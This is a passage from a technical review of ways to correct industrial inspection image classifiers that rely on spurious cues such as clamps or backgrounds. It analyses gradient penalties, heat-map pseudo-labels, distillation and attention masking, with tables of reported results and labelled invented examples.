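CFKD still worked on the squares and the faces with tags when the correlation was complete. Methods that give more weight to the rare images that break the correlation can't do this, because the training set then contains none. The follicle result is also relevant to inspection. A heat map highlights places in the image, so a user could hardly use one to mark size as irrelevant, but a judge can see that a follicle has only grown.

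The correction depends on the judge's knowledge. When the judge chose at random which pictures to keep, accuracy fell to chance. A human judge and one that checked the changes against masks of the relevant feature both improved the model. However, Bender and colleagues compared the judges only on the squares. For most experiments, they used an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A factory with such data could train its inspection model on them directly. In practice, it would need inspectors to judge the pictures, which the researchers acknowledge becomes impractical with thousands of them.

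Accuracy also depends on the generator. With two older ones, it stayed at 51.1% on the squares. A generator for inspection images would have to draw convincing hairline cracks, which none of these five tasks tested.

### A clean map from a model that still uses the clamp

All methods that train on explanations reward the model for producing an acceptable map, and it may learn to do so while still using the spurious feature. Lee's experiment with Clef-flash came close to showing this, because training improved the head's attention map without tying it to the verdict.

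The gradient penalty has a specific loophole, which Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analysed. A gradient describes only tiny changes around one image. In an invented example, let $c$ be the brightness of the clamp, which is 0 or 1 in every training image, and suppose that on parts without a visible crack the model's margin is

$$m(c) = -2 + 4\,(3c^2 - 2c^3)$$

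The slope is $24c(1-c)$, which is zero at both $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, and a gradient map shows nothing on the clamp. But the margin is −2 with one clamp and +2 with the other, so swapping the first for the second raises the probability of "defective" from 12% to 88%.

Heo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network. The irrelevant feature had almost no slope at the training points, yet the network's decisions varied with it. Strong smoothing, which keeps the weights small, fixed this by preventing the output from bending between the training points. But smoothing can weaken the response to real defects.

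Heo and colleagues propose changing the marked region during training and penalising wrong answers on the changed images, including the worst changes a search can find. This resembles CAIPI, but the search looks for changes that cause errors in the current model. The search becomes harder as the marked region grows, since there are more ways to change it. Heo and colleagues therefore got the best results by combining their method with the gradient penalty.

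*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the largest gradient found in a neighbourhood around each image. In the clamp example, the slope is already 2.16 at $c = 0.1$, so a search that far from the training image would expose the problem. The neighbourhood must be large enough, because if it covers only 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1, the model's output can still jump in between without being penalised. Ghitu et al. report that annotations on 20% of the training images were enough to effectively mitigate the reliance on spurious features.

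When the penalty is applied at a late layer, the network could also still use the background even if the Grad-CAM map is dark there. Each cell in that layer draws on a wide area of the image, so a cell over the leaf can contain information about the agar next to it. Schramowski and colleagues chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the maps, but looking at the maps can't rule this out. Their tests with a different background are much better evidence of whether the network relies on the background.

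An alternative is to use explanations that are part of the decision. Müller, März and colleagues (2022), in *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control*, found that standard heat maps did not reliably highlight defects on castings. They trained a network on 86 hand-drawn masks to mark the defects, and used a separate program to learn rules about the size, shape and position of the marked areas. Only these rules decide whether a part is acceptable, so rejecting a rule corrects the basis of the decision. However, the marking network could still rely on a spurious feature such as a clamp.

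For any of these methods, the measurement that exposes a merely cosmetic correction is the share of verdicts that change when the spurious feature changes and the defect doesn't. An engineer should measure it on new images before and after the correction, and compare it with an equally large edit to an unimportant area. These invented figures show two possible outcomes:

| | Before correction | Only the map has changed | The model has changed |
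|---|---|---|---|
| Map brightness on the clamp | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Verdicts changed by swapping the clamp | 70 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Verdicts changed by replacing plain metal | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The test should include both sound parts with the dark clamp and defective parts with the light one, since a model may have unlearned the cue in only one direction. It should also use real clamps rather than the random patterns from a CAIPI correction, because the model may have learned to ignore only those patterns. Gramelt and colleagues could apply the same test to NearCAIPI by adding a stamp to the defective welds in the training set, running the corrections, and then testing the model on stamped sound welds.

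## Correcting a model with maps made without manual labels

Marking regions by hand takes inspectors' time. Kauffmann and colleagues' blur layer needed no defect masks but removes only fine detail. A trained classifier can produce a heat map for every image without human help, so several groups have used such maps as training targets for another model. But a heat map shows, at best, what the classifier relied on, which may be a fixture rather than the defect.

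### A second classifier trained on stored maps

In *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the same kind of network twice. In their experiments, the first network is a VGG16 classifier that learns from images labelled only as sound or defective. They then use LayerCAM or FullGrad to compute a heat map for each training image, and store the maps. LayerCAM resembles Grad-CAM but gives every position in a feature map its own weight, which preserves finer detail. FullGrad adds up contributions from all layers, including those of the network's constant terms.

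The second classifier has the same architecture plus a segmentation branch. Otsu's method, which chooses a brightness cut-off automatically, turns each stored map into a pseudo-label that marks the bright pixels as defective. The branch learns to reproduce the pseudo-label while the rest of the network learns to classify. The total loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{seg}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{k}{K}$$

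where $L_{\text{seg}}$ penalises disagreement with the pseudo-label, $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong verdicts, and $k$ is the current pass through the training data out of $K$. With 100 passes, the maps have 75% of the weight after 25 passes and 25% after 75. Dong and colleagues reduce the weight because they don't expect the pseudo-labels to be completely accurate.

The segmentation branch also receives the stored map as an input channel alongside the image features. The highest and average values of the branch's output go to the final classification layers.

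Dong and colleagues describe this as keeping the second model's heat maps consistent with the stored ones, but their loss only compares the branch's output with the pseudo-label, without computing a heat map for the second model. Since the branch receives the stored map as an input channel, it could achieve a low loss by thresholding that channel, without learning anything from the image. They also don't explain where the channel comes from for a new product. If the first classifier has to supply it, running the system takes more computation than they claim, and any fixture the first classifier highlights directly affects the second one's prediction.

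### Gains on two datasets

The experiments use two public datasets. KolektorSDD has images of electric motor commutators, 52 with defects and 347 without. KolektorSDD2 has 246 training images with defects and 2,085 without, and 110 test images with defects and 894 without.

The measure is average precision (AP). It ranks the test images from highest to lowest defect score. For each defective image, it calculates the share of images up to and including that one that are defective, then averages these shares. If the ranking is defective, sound, defective, the AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%.

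MixSup, MaMiNet and MFFPA, three of the methods in the comparison, can also learn from defect masks:

| Method | Defective images with human masks | AP, KolektorSDD | AP, KolektorSDD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | None | 74.6% | 85.0% |
| MixSup | None | 93.4% | 73.3% |
| MaMiNet | None | 98.5% | 80.0% |
| MFFPA | None | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| Stored maps | None | 100% | 93.9% |
| MFFPA | All | 100% | 95.6% |
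| MaMiNet | All | 100% | 96.2% |

On KolektorSDD2, the stored maps did about as well without masks as MFFPA did with 53 to 126 masks. The perfect score on KolektorSDD is weaker evidence, because the tables imply that 33 of the 52 defective images were used for training, which would leave only 19 for testing.

An ablation, which removes part of a method to see what it contributes, gives these results for KolektorSDD2:

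| Count | 0 | 16 | 53 | 126 | 246 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, LayerCAM | 68.9% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| AP, FullGrad | 68.9% | 88.3% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

Dong and colleagues don't define the count, but it is probably the number of stored maps used in training. It can hardly be the number of human masks, because the LayerCAM result for a count of 246 is the same 93.94% that the main comparison lists under zero masks. If the count does refer to stored maps, 16 maps raised AP by about 20 points, and on KolektorSDD five maps raised it from 84.8% to at least 99.6%.

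These gains are very large, given that the first classifier derived the maps from the same images and labels. The extra branch or the additional training might account for some of them. Giving each image a stored map from a different image would test this, much as Deng and Lee tested whether maps respond to individual defects. If AP stayed high, the locations in the maps would not explain the gains.

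### What the second classifier inherits

Suppose the first classifier relies on a clamp in 30% of the 246 defective training images, or about 74. In those images, the pseudo-label marks the clamp as defective and the crack as sound. The loss for a pixel is $-\log$ of the probability that the branch gives to the stored label:

| Pixel | Stored label | Loss if defect probability is 0.1 | Loss if defect probability is 0.9 |
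|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Defective | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Crack | Sound | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Training therefore rewards the branch for repeating the mistake and penalises it for finding the crack.

How much of the mistake remains after retraining depends on the other images. If the same clamp appears in all 246 images and the maps mark it in only 74, the branch minimises its loss by giving the clamp a defect probability of about 0.3. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the mistake mostly disappears. But if those 74 images have a dark clamp and the others a light one, the pseudo-labels always mark the dark clamp as defective, and the branch can learn to do the same perfectly. Spurious features tend to produce consistent errors like this second one, which retraining can't average out.

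Reducing the weight of the maps doesn't solve this. By the end of training, nearly all the weight is on the sound and defective labels, which led the first classifier to use the clamp.

Dong and colleagues warn that models may rely on spurious features such as background texture, lighting or accidental correlations, and they expect the stored maps to reduce this reliance. However, they describe no step that filters out bad maps, and they didn't plant a spurious cue. Their test images come from the same datasets as the training images, so relying on a spurious feature could raise the AP. They report in the abstract that the new heat maps are more concentrated, but the experiments include no comparison of maps. The results are therefore evidence that accuracy improved on similar images, but they don't show that the model relied less on spurious features.

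### Copying the maps of a cleaner model

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in experiments with everyday photographs, a student's Grad-CAM maps moved towards its teacher's, whether or not the teacher's maps were correct.

They also trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour. An ordinary student gave the same answer before and after such a change for 71.3% of images. A student trained to match the teacher's class probabilities did so for 82.1%, although its own training included no colour changes. A student could presumably learn to rely on tray colour from its teacher in the same way.

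Inheritance is useful when the teacher is good. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a term to the distillation loss that rewards similar heat maps:

$$L = L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(E_T, E_S)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{KD}}$ compares the two networks' class probabilities, and $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's maps. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, the extra term raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%, but with the full dataset accuracy stayed at 71.8%. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that stored maps also work if they get the same crops and flips as the images, so stored maps can plausibly help when defects are rare. But in the test with misleading backgrounds, the researchers used a teacher that had already learned to ignore the background.

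Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, show how much a clean teacher can achieve. In one experiment, every object class had its own type of background in training. The teacher saw the same pictures with the background replaced by random noise, while the student saw the originals. The table gives the student's accuracy on three test sets:

| What the student learns from | Usual backgrounds | New backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
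|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Teacher's class probabilities | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| Teacher's Grad-CAM maps | 66.7% | 29.6% | 23.8% |
| Teacher's layer-wise relevance propagation maps | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Copying the relevance maps removed nearly all the student's dependence on backgrounds, but copying Grad-CAM maps did not, even though the teacher did not use them. Bassi and colleagues' explanation is that a network can match a Grad-CAM map and still use the background. Gradient penalties and LayerCAM have the same weakness when applied at late layers.

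A student model can also rely on spurious features even if its teacher doesn't. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), a planted cue in the training images made the students' maps less similar to the teacher's, and with one method the correlation between them became negative.

Bassi and colleagues' teacher ignored backgrounds because a person or a separate segmentation model had outlined the objects. Dong and colleagues' teacher lacks this advantage because it learns from the same images and labels as the second classifier. A factory could do something similar to outlining by erasing a clamp from all its training images before training the teacher, but the factory would first have to suspect that the clamp could mislead the classifier.

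### Turning heat maps into defect labels

Heat maps can also supply labels for a segmentation model. In *Region-Aware CAM*, Dong, Zou and colleagues (2025) start with a VGG16 trained on image-level labels. They compute its heat maps with a variant of Grad-CAM that sets small gradients to zero during backpropagation, because they found that small gradients are more likely to come from the background. They then convert the maps into pseudo-labels with Otsu's method and use these in place of manual labels to train DeepLabv3, a standard segmentation network.

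They measured the results by intersection over union (IoU) with human masks:

| Source of the predicted defect | IoU, KolektorSDD | IoU, KolektorSDD2 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM map | 16.3% | 42.0% |
| Region-aware map | 25.2% | 45.5% |
| DeepLabv3 trained on pseudo-labels | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepLabv3 trained on human masks | 53.9% | 60.0% |

DeepLabv3 scored much higher than the maps used as its training labels, probably because it couldn't learn their scattered errors. On KolektorSDD2 it came within 2.4 points of the same network trained on human masks. The scores are computed against human masks, so they are also some evidence that the classifier's maps weren't mostly on a fixture. But the scores are averages, so the maps could still be on a fixture in a minority of images.

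*Region-Aware CAM* also makes it less clear why the stored maps helped in the 2026 experiments. On KolektorSDD, only 18% of the pixels that LayerCAM marked and 14% of those that FullGrad marked were on the defect. The 2026 experiments used the same dataset, map methods, type of network and cut-off rule, yet five FullGrad maps were enough for an AP of 100%. The gain therefore can't have required accurate outlines, though the maps could still have given a rough location, because many of the pixels outside the defect may have been close to it.

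A spurious region can become a labelled defect at the cut-off step. Otsu's method divides the pixels into a dark and a bright group and picks the cut-off that maximises

$$w_0 w_1(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the groups' shares of the pixels and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ their average scores. In an invented map of 10,000 pixels, a clamp covers 900 pixels that score 0.9, a crack covers 100 that score 0.4, and the other 9,000 score 0.05. There are two possible ways to divide them:

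| Bright group | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| Clamp and crack | 0.0576 |
| Clamp only | 0.0586 |

Otsu's method picks the second, so the pseudo-label marks the clamp as the defect and the crack as sound metal. The original heat map showed some evidence on the crack, but the pseudo-label discards it. If many pictures have the same problem, the segmentation network learns to outline clamps. Its sharp-edged output would look more convincing than the blurry heat map, despite coming from the same mistake.

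### Letting the network choose where to look

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, in *AIM* (2025), don't copy maps from an earlier model. Their network learns masks over its own internal features, using only image labels. At several stages, a small extra network decides which positions to keep, and the software sets the features at all other positions to zero:

$$O = T \odot B$$

Here $T$ contains the processed features, $B$ is a grid of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies them position by position. The network classifies from the remaining features, starting with coarse features from late stages and adding finer ones from earlier stages. An optional penalty $(r-\tau)^2$ pushes the share of kept positions, $r$, towards a target $\tau$. The target starts at 100% and gradually falls during training, usually to 25% or 35%.

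Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on two datasets of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds. In Waterbirds-100%, which Rao and colleagues also used, backgrounds match the birds in every training picture but not in the test pictures. TravelingBirds has 200 species, each with its own type of scene in training and a random one in testing. For Waterbirds, the table gives the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The AIM figures are the best across the settings tested.

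| Network | Waterbirds-100%, without AIM | With AIM | TravelingBirds, without AIM | With AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6% | 78.1% | 59.5% | 77.4% |
| ResNet50 | 41.3% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |
| ResNet101 | 36.5% | 38.8% | 19.5% | 45.1% |

The gain for ConvNeXt-tiny on Waterbirds-100% is impressive for a method that uses no masks or boxes, and all four ConvNeXt-tiny settings reached at least 73.6%. But the improvement depends heavily on the network. The other setting for ResNet50 scored 40.1%, slightly worse than ResNet50 without AIM.

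In Waterbirds-100%, the background predicts the labels as well as the bird does, so the labels give no reason for a network to rely on the bird. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that can't keep every feature will keep those that generalise best. The preference for the bird may also come from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, where they learned to recognise objects, and from the limit on area, which favours a compact bird over a wide landscape.

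The heat maps improved less consistently than the accuracy. With one setting, ConvNeXt-tiny's worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 77.1%, but the share of Grad-CAM evidence on the bird stayed at 57.2%. In a user study, which measured only the maps' plausibility, 107 people compared pairs of maps and chose AIM's as better focused on the object 70.7% of the time.

### When the defect is a small part of the object

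In the bird pictures, the whole bird is relevant and the background is the spurious feature. In inspection, most of the object is usually irrelevant too. *Region-Aware CAM* notes that defects often cover less than 5% of an image. A mask that keeps a casting and removes the tray would prevent some errors, but it would also keep any stamp, sticker or print on the casting.

One of ConvNeXt-tiny's stages has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so a 25% mask keeps 49 of them. A crack that covers 2% of the image takes up about four, which leaves 45 for other parts of the image. A 10% mask would still leave about 16. On a version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern, smaller masks worked slightly better, with a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% for a 10% mask and 91.9% for a 40% mask. But limiting the mask's size favours compact features, whether or not they are relevant. A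 batch stamp fits into a small mask as easily as a crack does, and more easily than a broad patch of discoloured metal.

AIM's results on Hard-ImageNet are probably a better guide to inspection than its results on birds. The dataset has 15 classes, such as space bars and seat belts, that appear with strong spurious cues, and the objects are often small or off-centre. For ConvNeXt-tiny, 36.6% of the Grad-CAM evidence fell on the object. With 25% masks this rose to at most 40.1%, and with 35% masks it fell to about 33%. Alshami and colleagues didn't test AIM on industrial defects, so an engineer should expect it to help mainly against reliance on backgrounds.

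### Cheap checks from outside the model

The maps from these methods don't show whether a bright region is a defect, so the engineer needs outside information. A few masks are often the easiest to get. If 30% of the stored maps highlight a clamp, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector can click on each defect instead of drawing its full outline, because a click is enough to check whether the bright region is in the right place. Estimating how common the problem is takes more images. If six of 20 maps miss the defect, the true share could be from about 12% to 54%.

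Full masks can also be used as training data. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, training on masks for 16 of the 246 defective images in KolektorSDD2 raised MaMiNet's AP from 80.0% to 89.7%. A factory that has to draw some masks anyway may be safer training on them than relying on stored maps alone.

The engineer can test whether the verdict depends on the suspected cue by photographing sound parts with and without it, which requires no defective parts. Suppose the first classifier rejects 30 of 50 sound parts in a dark clamp and 2 of 50 in a light one. If the second classifier rejects 29 and 2, it has the same problem, however good its AP is. If it rejects none of the 50 parts in the dark clamp, she can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such parts is below about 6%. To complete the test, she would also need to photograph defective parts in the light clamp.

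If nobody suspects a particular cue, images from another production line are more useful, because the fixtures, lighting and camera will probably differ. Each image only needs to be labelled sound or defective. A drop in accuracy on these images doesn't identify the cause, since the products or defects may also differ, and the check will miss any cue that both lines share. The engineer can run it on the first classifier before storing any of its maps, and a large drop would be a good reason not to train a second model on those maps.
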